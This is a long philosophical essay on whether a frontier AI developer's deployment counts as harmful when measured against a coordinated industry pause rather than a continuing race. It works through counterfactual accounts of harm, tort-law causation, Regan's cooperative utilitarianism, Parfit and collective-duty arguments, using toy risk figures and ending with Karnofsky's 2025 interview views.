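The most popular account of harm is the counterfactual comparative account. On this view, which Hanna (2015) states formally in *Harm*, an event is harmful overall for someone if that person is better off in the closest possible world where the event doesn't occur. Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis used closest worlds to explain the word "would". On their account, "if she had struck the match, it would have lit" is true if the match lights in the worlds that differ as little as possible from ours, apart from her striking it.

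To judge the careful developer's deployment, we therefore change its decision and as little else as we can. The rival has its own investors and plans, so it carries on, and the baseline risk is 21%. Against that baseline, the deployment makes people slightly safer, so it isn't harmful. A world in which both developers pause is further from ours, because the rival's pause is a second change that the first didn't cause. The account excludes the pause baseline unless the careful developer's pause would have led its rival to pause too.

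A small chance of that is enough to change the verdict. If q is the probability that the rival would have paused in response, the risk in percentage points when the careful developer abstains is

5q + 21(1 − q) = 21 − 16q

Deployment is worse than abstaining when this is below 20, which happens when q is above 1/16, or about 6%. But the added risk reaches the full 15 points only if the rival was certain to follow. A developer's influence over its rivals has to be estimated from evidence.

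The case for the pause baseline shouldn't rest on what philosophers call "backtracking", which is reasoning from a different decision to a different past. Here, that would mean arguing that a company under heavy commercial pressure would probably hold back only if something had changed for everybody, such as a new treaty, and that its rival would then have held back too. Norcross (2008) illustrates the problem in *Utility, Determinism, and Possibility*. Mary, a kindergarten teacher, loses a leg in an explosion and hops into a burning room in time to save one of two children. She is too sensible to try to run on one leg, so if she had chosen to run, she would have had both legs and saved both children. That doesn't mean she could have saved both. Norcross thinks it is ad hoc simply to ban backtracking, but allowing it here would measure the effect of the treaty instead of the company's decision.

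In *Harm, baselines, and the worse than nothing account*, Immerman reaches the race baseline by a different argument. Immerman compares what you did to someone with doing nothing to them, and argues that a good baseline replaces the act with something neutral and holds external factors constant. A doctor who slows a disease isn't responsible for the disease, so the baseline has to include it. A rival that would deploy regardless is also external, but the baseline has to exclude anything the careful developer provoked its rival into doing, because that isn't external.

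"Doing nothing" can mean being present but inactive, or being absent. Eggleston defends the standard account of harm in *Some Acts Really Harm*, and Norcross (2025) replies in *Harm, Context, Blame, and Significance* that these two baselines can give opposite results. Suppose someone at a control panel presses a button that causes terrible pain, though slightly less than pressing nothing would have. A bystander would have pressed another, harmless button, but wandered off after seeing that the panel was occupied. The person who pressed the button helped the victim compared with standing idle, but harmed them compared with never having been there. Similarly, a company's latest release might lower the risk even if its founding raised it by starting a race. Amodei's defence of Anthropic's existence needs a baseline without the company, while an assessment of one release needs a baseline in which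 the company exists but doesn't release the model.

### The killer with a replacement

The standard objection to the counterfactual account is that it excuses a killer if someone else would have killed the victim anyway. Suppose an assassin shoots a man whom a second assassin would otherwise have shot a moment later. The victim is hardly worse off than he would have been, so the account implies that the first assassin did him almost no harm, which seems absurd. A company appears to use the same excuse when it says someone else would have built its model anyway.

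One reply is that an act can be wrong without being harmful. Eggleston argues roughly this about the control panel, saying that the person who pressed the painful button benefited the victim but deserves little credit, because there were strong moral reasons to press a different one. If so, a developer's claim that its deployment wasn't harmful could be true and still be a poor defence.

A second reply changes the comparison. In *Counterfactual harm*, Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) give an example in which Alice steals Bob's golf clubs just before Eve would have stolen them. To calculate the "direct harm", they remove Alice's theft but assume Eve still does nothing, as she actually did. Bob keeps his clubs in this comparison, so Alice harmed him.

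This doesn't produce a pause baseline in the AI case, because the reckless developer actually deploys rather than waiting as a replacement. If we hold its actual behaviour fixed, it still deploys. We can also hold fixed its use of the safety techniques that the careful developer published. In the earlier story, the careful developer's model adds 2 points of danger, and its techniques make the rival's model 3 points less dangerous. Removing the model but keeping the techniques gives a baseline of 18%, so the direct harm is 2 points. The assassin objection may therefore justify attributing 2 points of harm to the careful developer instead of 1 point of benefit, but it doesn't justify attributing 15 points of harm.

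The result would be different if the careful developer had deployed first and its rival had given up. The actual risk would then be 7%. The risk would be 5%, as in the pause world, if the careful developer had not deployed and the rival had still been inactive.

Richens and colleagues think direct harm is sometimes the wrong measure. In one of their cases, Alice steals $1 from Bob, which prevents Eve from stealing $2. In another, Eve is about to torture Bob to death, and Alice, who is too far away to stop her, shoots Bob to spare him the pain. The two cases have the same causal structure, but intuitively only the theft harms Bob. Richens and colleagues explain the difference by pointing out that Alice shoots because of what Eve would otherwise do. By this reasoning, a developer that deploys to make its rival safer could ask to be judged by the total effect, −1, while one that deploys for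 profit and happens to make its rival safer would be judged by the direct harm, 2. Most AI companies would presumably claim the first motive, and many have both.

Harm can also matter when the total effect is beneficial. Richens and colleagues compare two treatments for a disease that kills half of untreated patients. The first cures 60% and does nothing for the rest; the second cures 80% and kills 20%. Both have an 80% survival rate, but half of the people the second treatment kills would have lived without it, so it harms 10% of patients while the first harms nobody. A doctor who wants to avoid causing harm will prefer the first.

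If the careful developer causes catastrophes in 2% of cases and prevents different ones in 3%, its deployment has an expected harm of 2 percentage points and an expected benefit of 3. Someone who gives harms more than 1.5 times as much weight as benefits should reject the deployment, even when comparing it with the race baseline.

### Letting the context choose

Norcross draws a more radical conclusion from cases like these. In one case, an agent can press one of ten buttons, numbered 0 to 9, and the number on it is how many people will die. If the agent presses nothing, ten will die. The agent presses 9, and would otherwise have pressed nothing. The world is better than it would have been, but nobody would call this a good act, since pressing 0 was just as easy.

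Norcross thinks an act harms someone if it leaves them worse off than the "appropriate alternative" would have. He thinks the context of the conversation determines which alternative is appropriate, so no single formula gives the right comparison in every case. Suppose a father writes a will leaving half his estate to a son who would have inherited all of it without a will. On Norcross's view, the will counts as harming the son if the conversation is about his plans for the money, but as benefiting him if it is about how little he deserves.

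On this view, the pause baseline is sometimes the right one. A critic at a conference about why the industry failed to stop could be right to say that a release was harmful, and a chief executive at a board meeting about whether to leave the market could be right to say that the same release wasn't. They wouldn't be contradicting each other, just as two people on the phone can both be right when one says it is raining "here" and the other says it isn't.

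Context can't make every alternative an appropriate one for comparison. Norcross imagines a comic-book fan who takes over an hour to drive to his grandmother after she falls. His friends joke that he harmed her by not swinging between the buildings like Spiderman. Talking about that option doesn't make it an appropriate alternative, and Norcross suggests that the principle "ought implies can" may rule it out. But he also allows comparisons with acts that, strictly speaking, the agent couldn't have performed, because if determinism is true, nobody could ever have done otherwise. A pause would be a natural choice of alternative if the developers had turned it down, but hard to defend if they had no way to arrange it.

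This flexibility means there is no longer one answer to whether a deployment was harmful. Eggleston objects that people think harm depends on an act and its effects, not on the conversation about it. Norcross replies that people once thought the standards of politeness were universal too. He also accepts that harm has basically no role in fundamental moral thinking. In his view, once we know how the agent's options compare, calling one of them harmful adds nothing morally important.

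Sinnott-Armstrong, in *From Contextualism to Contrastivism in Moral Theory*, argues that it is hard to specify which alternative a context selects, and recommends making the contrast part of the claim. This seems right for a safety specification, since a computer checking a proof has no conversational context from which to infer the contrast. "Harmful compared with a coordinated pause" and "harmful compared with the race" are both definite claims. Carlson, in *More Problems for the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm and Benefit*, doubts that appeals to context or contrast can save the counterfactual account, which he considers incompatible with the moral relevance of harm. Stating the contrast makes the claim clear, but we still need a reason to care about that particular contrast.

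### A default that norms can set

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, supply such a reason by adding a default, a level of well-being that people can reasonably expect. In simple form, an act harms someone if:

1. they end up below the default, and
2. the act, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one. (In testing this, we may hold some other facts as they actually were.)

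The act is "strictly" harmful if, in addition, the alternative wouldn't in fact have led to something even worse.

Norms and customs can both set the default. An American waiter can expect a tip, so a customer who doesn't leave one harms him, but where nobody expects tips, the same customer merely fails to benefit him. Beckers and colleagues accept that reasonable people may disagree about the default, and consider it an advantage that their definition shows where the disagreement lies.

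Suppose the default is a coordinated pause, which gives a 95% chance of avoiding catastrophe. The definition is for definite outcomes, so we have to treat this chance as the outcome. *Quantifying Harm* (2022), by the same three researchers, measures the amount of harm from the default or from the alternative outcome, whichever is lower. The results are:

| Act under review | Chance of safety now | Chance with the alternative | Harmful? | Strictly harmful? | Amount |
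|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful developer deploys | 80% | 82% if the rival keeps the safety techniques, 79% in fact | Yes | No | 2 points |
| Reckless developer deploys | 80% | 93% | Yes | Yes | 13 points |
| Both deploy | 80% | 95% | Yes | Yes | 15 points |

If a pause is the default, the actual world is worse than the default, but the rival still deploys. The second condition still depends on what the act under review changed, and we can hold other facts only at their actual values. We find the 15-point difference only when we review both deployments as one event. The definition allows this and counts each deployment as part of the cause. Some philosophers similarly argue that several acts can together do a harm that none of them does alone. This doesn't settle what follows for each member of the group.

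The careful developer is in a similar position to the carmaker in another of Beckers and colleagues' examples. A self-driving car swerves into a fence to avoid a worse collision, injuring its driver, Bob. The manufacturer can admit that the car harmed Bob but argue that the harm was justified because it wasn't strict. A safety specification that prohibited strict harm, with a pause as the default, would let the careful developer deploy and stop the reckless one, which no limit on added risk relative to a pause could do.

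But Bob claims that he could have avoided both the fence and the collision if the car had alerted him. If alerting him is included as an option, the car strictly harmed him. Likewise, if the careful developer could have published its safety techniques without deploying its model, and the rival had still used them, the risk would have been 18%. Its deployment would then be strictly harmful by 2 percentage points, even without considering a pause. The developer's defence depends on the claim that rivals copy safety practices only from companies they compete with, or that it couldn't develop the techniques without a product to pay for them.

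The choice of default can also excuse too much. If industry custom set the default, it would be the race, with an 80% chance of safety. The actual world would meet that standard, so even the reckless developer's deployment would count as harmless. Richens and colleagues criticise the definition for results like this. If Alice steals money from Bob and Eve takes pity on him and replaces it, Bob ends up at the default, so Alice's theft doesn't count as a harm.

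They also object that the definition by Beckers and colleagues lets us hold other facts fixed. In their example, an officer doesn't try to rescue a drowning soldier, and an enemy sharpshooter kills the soldier. If the officer had tried, a different sharpshooter would have killed the soldier. The definition counts the officer's choice as a harm because it lets us assume that the second sharpshooter doesn't fire, even though a rescue attempt would have made him fire. The careful developer could make the same objection to the 82%, which comes from a world where its rival uses techniques that nobody published.

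Richens and colleagues prefer a default action to a default level of well-being, and leave the choice of action to whoever is asking about harm. The default might be giving a placebo when judging a medicine, or giving the treatment that clinical guidelines require when judging a negligent doctor, so norms can set this default too. But the default has to be an action of the agent under review. One developer can't perform the action "everyone abstains", so the pause baseline would fit their account only if we treated the developers as a single agent.

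### Several wrongdoers in tort law

Courts have heard defendants argue that the damage would have happened anyway. Suppose two campers each carelessly start a fire, the fires reach a house at the same moment, and either fire alone would have destroyed it. The usual test in American law is whether the harm would have occurred without the defendant's conduct. Under that test, neither camper would be liable, because the other's fire would have destroyed the house anyway.

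Section 27 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, closes this gap. Open Casebook's *Causation in Fact* reproduces the rule that if each of several acts would have caused the harm at the same time without the others, each is a factual cause. The Petrie-Flom Center (2022) traces this approach to the *Anderson* case, long cited for the principle that a wrongdoer can be liable even though another cause would have been enough to produce the harm. Sebok (2024) notes that section 27 firmly supports that principle. The rule applies even if the other cause is innocent, so a camper can't escape liability by showing that lightning started the other fire.

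This reasoning doesn't support the pause baseline, even though the court disregards the other wrongdoer's act, because the court does so on both sides of the comparison. It compares what one fire would have done alone with no fire at all. The equivalent here is each developer's added risk when its rival pauses, which is 2 points for the careful developer and 16 for the reckless one. The pause comparison removes the rival only from the baseline, so it counts the rival's risk against the careful developer as well as the developer's own.

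The rule also requires that each act would have been enough to cause the harm by itself. It fits Sempere's example of ten people who each release a dangerous model, if they all do so at once. It fits the two developers less well, because the careful one's model would rarely have caused the catastrophe alone.

Where the rule does apply, each wrongdoer counts as a cause of the whole harm. The same double counting made the pause comparison's charges add up to 30 points, but the law avoids collecting twice by treating causation and damages separately. According to Sebok's *Damages*, section 27 leaves the division of liability to a later section, which makes two wrongdoers both liable for all or part of the damages.

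Courts can also shift the burden of proof when nobody can tell which wrongdoer caused the harm. Under a draft of section 28 in the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts* (2005), if a victim sues everyone who wrongfully exposed them to a risk and shows that at least one of them caused the harm, each defendant may have to prove that it wasn't the cause. This could apply to developers after an AI catastrophe of unclear origin, if there were survivors to sue them, but it would still let a careful developer show that its own model wasn't responsible.

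The draft also describes how courts use statistics in cases about toxic substances. If exposure more than doubles the rate of a disease, a jury may generally find that it probably caused a particular victim's illness. The reckless developer's deployment easily passes this test, since it raises the risk from 7% to 20%. The careful developer's deployment would fail whether the rival deploys (the risk falls from 21% to 20%) or pauses (it rises from 5% to 7%). The careful developer's conduct would be part of something that passes only if the two deployments were counted together, since together they raise the risk from 5% to 20%.

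All these causation rules apply to conduct that is already wrongful, so a court needs some other reason, such as carelessness, to conclude that a developer shouldn't have deployed.

### If the baseline is what ought to have happened

The pause baseline seems to lack this independence. A critic who says that a deployment was wrong because it was harmful, and harmful because it was worse than a pause, has to explain why a pause is the right comparison. If the answer is that the developers ought to have paused, the argument is circular, because the critic has to assume that deploying was wrong to show that it was harmful.

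Petersen (2020), in *Harm and Criminalization*, makes a similar objection to the harm principle, which holds that the state should criminalise conduct because it is harmful. The principle's defenders use moral theory to narrow down which harms count. Petersen argues that once they have done that, moral theory alone can determine what to criminalise, and the harm principle is redundant.

Norms do sometimes set the baseline without circular reasoning. In *What is the explanatory role of the harm principle*, Tahzib quotes the philosopher Joseph Raz's view that one can harm people by denying them what is due to them. Richens and colleagues give the example of a shop assistant who refuses to hand over golf clubs that Bob has already paid for. She harms Bob, but a friend who decided not to give him any clubs wouldn't. Bob's payment entitled him to the clubs, and we can establish that he paid without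 first deciding whether anyone harmed him. A signed treaty could similarly entitle people to a pause, so a developer that broke it would leave them worse off than they were entitled to be. No such treaty is in force, so the critic needs another source for the norm.

Another way to avoid choosing a baseline would be to use an account of harm that doesn't compare the actual world with a hypothetical one. *A Hybrid Account of Harm* (Unruh, 2022) defends the view that being worse off than before can constitute harm, and also considers accounts on which being badly off is enough. A catastrophe that injured millions of people would clearly harm them on either view, whatever the developers ought to have done. But we would still have to decide which deployments caused it. Richens and colleagues point out that formal accounts of causation also rely on counterfactuals, so we would need to choose a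 baseline for that question.

The best reply is that the critic can show, without using the word "harmful", that the developers ought to have paused. The risks in the example are enough to rank the developers' joint options, and pausing together is the safest. If a pause was possible and its downsides didn't outweigh the 15 points of risk it would have removed, the developers had a strong reason to choose it together. Comparing the options with one another requires no default. The critic can then use the pause as a baseline to measure how far the actual world falls short of what the developers should have done.

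This reply works, but it changes what the critic can claim. The 15 points are now part of the reason the developers should have paused, so calling the deployment "harmful" against that baseline doesn't add another reason. A regulator who chose the pause baseline because a pause was obligatory couldn't then cite the deployment's failure against it as independent evidence of that obligation. The conclusion is also about what the developers should have done together, so it doesn't show that the careful developer should have paused alone.

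## What one developer owes when the group fails to coordinate

Even if the developers should have paused together, each company controls only its own decision. A group can do badly even when every member does the best it can given what the others do. In that case, a critic can condemn the industry without faulting any particular company.

### Two people with buttons

Regan (1980), in *Utilitarianism and Co-operation*, describes two people, Whiff and Poof, who each have a button. Neither can influence the other. The value of the outcome depends on who pushes:

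| | Poof pushes | Poof doesn't push |
|---|---|---|
| Whiff pushes | 10 | 0 |
| Whiff doesn't push | 0 | 6 |

Act-utilitarianism requires each person to do whatever has the best consequences in the circumstances, which include other people's behaviour. Suppose neither pushes. If Whiff alone had pushed, the value would have fallen from 6 to 0, so Whiff was right not to. The same is true of Poof. Both have fully complied with act-utilitarianism, and the result is 4 units worse than it could have been. (If both push, both have complied too. The theory permits either pattern.)

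Two equally careful AI developers could be in the same position. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 5% if both pause, and a developer deploying alone adds 10 percentage points, raising it to 15%. If both deploy, each uses the safety techniques the other publishes, so each model adds only 4 points and the total is 13%. Each developer can then truthfully report that its deployment lowers the risk from 15% to 13%, even though together they have raised it from 5% to 13%.

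In the earlier example with a careful and a reckless developer, unlike the case with two careful ones, most of the group's failure can be blamed on one member's bad choice. When both deploy, the reckless developer could cut the risk from 20% to 7% by stopping, so it isn't doing the best it can.

Regan shares the natural reaction that Whiff and Poof should obviously both push, but points out that act-utilitarianism isn't what makes it obvious. If Poof doesn't push, the theory requires Whiff not to push either.

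Derek Parfit (1988), in *What We Together Do*, an unfinished draft, replies that the example is a puzzle for theorists and not for people making decisions. He separates the act that would be right if we knew all the facts from the act that is right given our evidence. Suppose ten miners are trapped together by rising floodwater, and are equally likely to be in either of two shafts. Closing one gate saves all ten if they are in the first shaft, closing another saves all ten if they are in the second, and closing a third saves nine wherever they are. We should close the third gate, even though we know that closing one of the other two would save all ten.

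Whiff should likewise go by expected value. If Poof is equally likely to push or not, pushing is worth 5 on average and not pushing is worth 3. Pushing is better as long as the chance that Poof pushes is above 3/8. For the two careful developers, pausing gives the lower expected risk if the chance that the other one pauses is above one in six. The careful developer with a reckless rival needs a chance above one in three. (These are chances that the rival pauses anyway, and not in response.)

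This works well for Whiff and Poof, because pushing is the obvious way to reach the best outcome and each can expect the other to see that. AI companies have less reason to be confident about each other. Each has to predict what its rivals will do while they try to predict what it will do, and if they all predict a race, the prediction will come true. In *Doing Our Best*, Hayward (2023) objects to treating moral guidance as a reaction to the world as we find it, since what people think they ought to do partly determines what they will do. A chief executive who predicts that "our rivals will never stop" also gives those rivals a reason not to stop.

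### Cooperating with whoever is willing

Regan looked for a theory whose followers, however many there are, always produce the best results they can as a group, given how everyone else behaves. He proved that no theory can guarantee this if it only specifies which act each person should do. His own theory, co-operative utilitarianism, therefore includes a procedure:

1. Be ready to do your part in a joint effort to produce the best results.
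2. Work out who else is ready, understands the situation and has correctly identified the others who are.
3. Work out what everybody else will do.
4. Find the best plan for the willing group, given what the others will do.
5. Do your part in that plan.

If the careful developer and its rival are both willing to cooperate, the best plan is for both to pause. If the rival isn't willing, the careful developer is the only member of the willing group. Regan calls this "co-operating with the empty class". The developer then does the best it can alone. In the example, that means deploying, since 20% is lower than 21%.

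The procedure matters most when only some developers are willing to pause. In a variant of the three-developer toy model, two developers have a 30% chance of alignment and are willing to pause, while the third has a 10% chance and will race whatever happens.

| What the two willing developers do | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Both race | 76.1% |
| One races, one pauses | 76.8% |
| Both pause | 72.0% |

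Each willing developer lowers the risk by 0.7 points by racing if the other is racing too. They are in Whiff and Poof's position. Regan's procedure has them both pause, which lowers the risk by 4.1 points even though the reckless developer keeps racing.

Pausing isn't always the better choice, though. If the two willing developers each had a 50% chance of alignment, racing together would lower the risk to 62.8%, so they should race.

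The second step is the hard one in practice, because two companies that would both pause may each think the other unwilling. On Regan's definition, a company that makes this mistake hasn't followed the theory successfully, so the mistake doesn't count against the theory, but the definition doesn't help companies avoid it. Nor can they tell from behaviour alone who is willing to pause. *Co-operative Utilitarianism*, a post on LessWrong, stresses the difference between following a theory and merely behaving as it directs. A developer that stopped training because it ran out of chips may well start again when more arrive, so others can't rely on it as a partner in a pause.

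### Acts that are wrong as part of a set

Parfit once defended a principle that could justify holding each developer responsible for what they all did. In *Five mistakes in moral mathematics* (1984), a chapter of *Reasons and Persons*, he claimed that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if that act makes no one worse off. Suppose two men shoot a third at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed him. Neither shooter made the victim worse off, given what the other did. On Parfit's principle, each still acted wrongly because together they killed him.

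To use this against a developer, we must know which acts belong to the set. If the two gunmen and a man dancing in the next street had all acted differently, the victim would have lived, but the dancer did nothing wrong. Petersson notes that something other than an act's marginal effect must determine whether it belongs, and looks to the act's relations to the other acts or its causal relation to the harm. We could try counting only the smallest group that could have prevented the harm. In the two-developer example, the reckless developer alone could have prevented 13 of the 15 points, so the careful one belongs to the smallest group only for the last 2.

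Parfit also rejected the idea that each participant in a joint effort produces a fixed share of the total. In *Does Participation Matter?*, Eggleston argues that Parfit's discussion is inconsistent about whether merely taking part in something matters morally.

Regan shows why shares are a bad guide to decisions. Suppose 100 people could each join a project that needs 60 of them, or work alone and produce 1 unit of value. If the project is worth 110 units and 99 people have joined, the last person would add nothing by joining, even though an equal share would be 1.1 units, more than they could produce alone. If the project is worth 50 units and 59 people have joined, the next person's share would be 0.83 units, less than they could produce alone, but the project would fail without them and all 50 units would be lost.

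The principle is more appealing where each act has a tiny effect on a great many people. Parfit imagines a thousand wounded men in the desert and a thousand other people who could each give a little water to be shared among them. No single contribution would make a noticeable difference to anyone. Shrader-Frechette (1987) argues that probabilistic risk assessment handles supposedly imperceptible effects better than Parfit's sets of acts do. That approach suits AI risk. A deployment that raises the chance of human extinction by 0.01 percentage points would make no perceptible difference to anyone's safety, but with 8 billion people alive, the expected toll is 800,000 deaths. We can object to that deployment without mentioning any other company.

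By 1988 Parfit had changed his mind and thought we never need to appeal to what people do together. He wrote that he had been wrong to infer from "they acted wrongly" that each of them did. A group can be strong even if each member is weak. Similarly, two people can together act wrongly, because they could have produced a better outcome, while each acts rightly given what the other does. He added that only individuals deserve blame, so group wrongdoing needn't make anyone blameworthy.

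That doesn't excuse the gunmen. If neither knew about the other, each had every reason to think he was killing someone, and acted wrongly on the evidence he had. If they had agreed to shoot together, each had already acted wrongly by making the other more likely to shoot. A company that persuaded others to race would have acted wrongly in the same way.

In another of Parfit's cases, a torturer's nephew is invited to press a button that slightly increases the pain of many victims. The machines are already half primed, and his uncle says a flash of lightning did it. Parfit thinks the nephew is doing the same thing whether lightning or other torturers primed the machines. If that is right, a developer that adds 2 points of risk does the same wrong whether the existing danger comes from rivals or from an asteroid. We then can't use the coordination gap to judge how badly that developer acted.

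Parfit's revised view is still demanding when a company could abstain without any downside. In Sempere's example of ten people who each release a copy of GPT-2, one abstention achieves nothing unless the other nine also abstain. But if abstaining has no downside and there is even the slightest chance that all the others will abstain, each person should abstain. Once abstaining has some downside, the problem has the same structure as Whiff and Poof's, and whether each person should abstain depends on how likely the others are to do so.

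### Professor Procrastinate

Philosophers have a parallel dispute about a single person who could do better than they will. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) illustrates it with Professor Procrastinate, whom a student asks to review a paper. If the professor agrees and reviews it, the student will get an excellent job. If the professor declines, someone else will give mediocre comments and the student will get a second-rate job. If the professor agrees but never does the review, the student will get no job. The professor could do the review but wouldn't do it after agreeing.

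Actualists think the professor should decline, because declining would actually turn out better than agreeing. Possibilists think the professor should agree, because agreeing is part of the best course available.

Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter, who used a version of the case in 1986, hold that the answer depends on which options we are considering. The professor ought to decline if the options are just agreeing and declining, but ought to agree and do the review if the options are complete courses of action. They accept that the professor can't meet both obligations, and they deny that someone who ought to do two things together ought to do each of them.

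Both views have awkward consequences. If the student's life depended on the review, possibilism would still imply that the professor ought to agree, even though the student would then die. Possibilists reply that the professor has a further, conditional obligation to decline if the review won't get written. Actualism seems to excuse people because of their own bad character. If a murderer will kill ten people tomorrow unless he kills one today, actualism implies that he ought to kill the one, although he could easily kill nobody.

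An AI company can be in the professor's position on its own. Suppose its best option is to train a powerful model and withhold it if it fails safety tests, its second best is not to train it, and its worst is to train it and release it regardless of the results. Suppose also that the company could withhold a failed model but wouldn't, because of commercial pressure. A possibilist would say the company should train the model, while an actualist would say it shouldn't. So judging companies by the best they could do isn't always the stricter policy.

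### When the failure is someone else's

The careful developer's choice resembles the professor's. Pausing, like agreeing to the review, is part of the best combination of actions, since the risk is 5% if both developers pause. But if the careful developer pauses and the rival deploys, the risk is 21%, the worst outcome, compared with 20% if both deploy.

Unlike the professor, who could do the review, the careful developer can't decide for its rival. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the possibilist Michael Zimmerman holds that what matters is what one can control. A possibilist therefore has no reason to tell the careful developer to pause alone, unless the developer could have persuaded its rival to follow. An actualist would agree, since the two camps disagree about people who won't do what they could, and in this case that is the rival.

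It also seems fairer to excuse the careful developer than the professor, because the professor's excuse is their own laziness and the developer's is somebody else's recklessness. But every company can use the developer's excuse. If two developers are both unwilling to pause, each can truthfully say that pausing would have been pointless because the other wouldn't have joined in.

*Excused by the unwillingness of others?* (2012) argues that this mutual excuse fails, because other people's unwillingness excuses you only if you would have played your part had they been willing to play theirs. This condition fits well with the first step of Regan's procedure, and a company could fail it. A developer that says it would stop if its rivals did, but works to prevent any agreement to stop together, can't use their unwillingness as an excuse.

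Lawford-Smith (2012), in *The Feasibility of Collectives' Actions*, works out in more detail what a group's duty requires of its members. Four furniture removers drop a piano on a child, and it takes all four to lift it. One of them, Kewa, expects the other three to run away, so he has no duty to strain at one corner of a piano that won't move. Lawford-Smith concludes that each mover ought to do his share unless he reasonably believes that another won't. That belief has to respond to evidence. If the other three are already bent over the piano waiting for Kewa, he can't get out of lifting by insisting that they won't help. Each mover's share also includes trying to persuade the others to help.

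By this standard, a company with good evidence that its rivals won't pause has no duty to pause alone, but it must try to change their minds.

The rule has an odd result if the movers agree not to lift. Each then reasonably believes that the others won't, so none has a duty to lift. Lawford-Smith accepts this and blames them for the agreement instead. *Excused by the unwillingness of others?* seems to give the better answer, since none of these movers was willing to lift.

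The condition about other people's behaviour also disappears when every contribution helps. If the child suffered less with each person who pushed, everyone should push regardless of the rest. In the original toy model, three developers are equally reckless and the risk falls with each one that stops, so each should stop whatever the others do. A developer can use its rivals' refusal to stop as an excuse only if stopping alone would make things worse or change nothing.

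### Whether an unorganised industry can have duties

The piano movers belong to a company, which can make decisions and carry them out. The AI industry has no such organisation, so it may not be capable of having a duty to pause. Lawford-Smith (2015), in *What 'We'?*, argues that groups such as "humanity" and "the affluent" have no duties because they can't act. Roughly, a group needs common goals, a procedure for assigning roles, and members who take its results into account in their own decisions to be an agent.

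In one of Lawford-Smith's examples, you and two friends come across a broken-down car that takes three people to push. Your friends dislike the driver and sit down by the road. You have no duty to push uselessly on your own. It would be good if all three of you pushed, and you should push if they show they are willing, but it doesn't follow that the three of you had a duty as a group.

The hardest case for this view comes from the philosopher Virginia Held. Seven strangers are in a subway car, and one of them strangles another over five minutes. Any two of the five bystanders could probably stop the attack without serious injury to themselves, but nobody moves. It is very natural to say that the five should have done something. Felix Pinkert and Anne Schwenkenbecher have both used this case to argue that people can have duties together without forming an organised group.

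Lawford-Smith offers two replies. The first is that shared norms may organise the bystanders well enough for them to count as an agent after all. The second, which Lawford-Smith is more inclined to accept, is that we need only consider what individuals should have done. Each bystander should have watched for signs that others were ready to act and been prepared to act with them.

AI companies are harder to describe as a group with a duty than the bystanders in the subway car, who all want the attack to end, can see what to do and would risk little by doing it. The companies disagree about whether a pause is desirable, and those that want one could choose among very different designs. But a duty to organise is easier to attribute to them than to seven strangers on a train, because there are only a few leading companies, they know one another and they have had much longer than five minutes.

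The dispute also concerns what groups are able to do. In the 2012 paper, Lawford-Smith derives a group's abilities from those of its members. On this view, the German army was unable to overthrow Hitler, even though it had the weapons and training, because no soldier had a realistic way to do his part. Any soldier who started to plan a coup would soon have confided in an informant and probably been executed. On a looser test, people can do something together if each can do a part, the parts are compatible, and they could in principle combine them on purpose. That sort of ability comes in degrees, and it may be too slight to support a duty when success is very unlikely.

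Each AI company can halt its own training, and no company's halt prevents the others from halting, so the industry easily passes the looser test. It would be less likely to pass Lawford-Smith's stricter test if, for example, investors would immediately replace any chief executive who tried to halt training.

### Judging the industry and judging one company

Most of these views allow the pause baseline as a standard for the industry. For Parfit in 1988, the 15 points in the two-developer example measure how much worse the developers did together than they could have done. For Regan, they measure what full cooperation would have achieved. Possibilists can say that the industry ought to have paused if they treat it as a single agent, and Jackson and Pargetter's approach gives the same answer when applied to options the developers could take jointly. Lawford-Smith would have to say that, unless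 the companies were organised, the 15 points show only how much better a pause would have been, not that the industry failed in a duty.

Only Parfit's 1984 principle could be used to hold one company responsible for all 15 points. Parfit later abandoned it, and in this example the most obvious way of deciding who belongs to the harmful set would make the careful developer responsible for at most 2 of those points.

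A fairer standard for one company depends on who else was willing to pause. If nobody else was, a company that stood ready to pause should be judged against the race baseline, where the careful developer scores −1. It may still have done too little to persuade the others, but comparing risks won't show that. The reckless developer does badly even against the race baseline, scoring +13, and can't improve its position by pointing to a rival that would have paused with it.

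If some rivals were willing to pause, the right baseline is one in which the willing developers hold back and the unwilling ones carry on. By that measure, the two willing companies that raced anyway in the three-developer example are together responsible for 4.1 points of risk. Measured against a full pause, they would be responsible for 76.1 points, nearly all of which they could have prevented only by stopping a company that had no intention of joining them. Measured against the race, each would appear to have lowered the risk by 0.7 points, and their avoidable mistake of racing when both were willing to hold back would not be counted.

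## Checking whether a pause was attainable

A critic who blames a developer for falling short of a coordinated pause has to show that the pause was attainable, meaning that the parties could have brought it about by steps open to them. Otherwise the comparison shows only that a different world would have been safer. Five questions cover most of what matters:

1. Did enough parties want it? "Enough" means enough to stop all the leading developers, so one government with power over several companies can count for more than the companies do.
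2. Could the parties have verified that the others had stopped?
3. Was it lawful, or could they have made it lawful in time?
4. Would it have held against outsiders who carried on?
5. Did the developer under review try to bring it about?

The answers to the four questions about the pause itself depend on one another, so multiplying their probabilities would probably make the pause look less likely than it is. Four answers at 50% each, for example, would give only about 6%. Governments that badly wanted a pause could change the laws in its way and pay for inspectors, so most of the uncertainty is about who wants one.

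The answers also depend on the date. Inspection systems take a long time to build, so a pause could be unattainable in December 2026 even if it would have been attainable had the parties started work in July 2025.

### July 2025: do AI companies wish they could slow down?

In an interview recorded in July 2025 with the podcast host Robert Wiblin, Holden Karnofsky argued that the AI race isn't mainly a coordination problem. Karnofsky co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and joined Anthropic that year. He first granted critics that if everyone wanted to go slowly and raced only to keep up, racing would be like littering, and people should ask what would happen if everyone who thinks like them did the same. He also thinks the world would ideally move a lot slower, and he rates humanity's handling of AI close to 0 out of 10.

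Karnofsky's disagreement is about the facts. He thinks too many of the people building AI don't believe in the risks or don't care about them. Some might happily accept a 10% chance of destroying the world in return for a 10% chance of building the most successful business of all time. These people wouldn't slow down if others did. If Anthropic left the race, they would celebrate and find it easier to hire. Even if everyone who shares his worries stayed away from AI companies, he thinks AI development would slow only slightly and the world would be worse off overall.

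Karnofsky also considers whether his leaving the race would correlate with others leaving it. On some theories of rational choice, people should consider such correlations as well as what their decision causes, since others who reason the same way will probably decide the same way. He thinks there is little or no correlation between his leaving and many others leaving.

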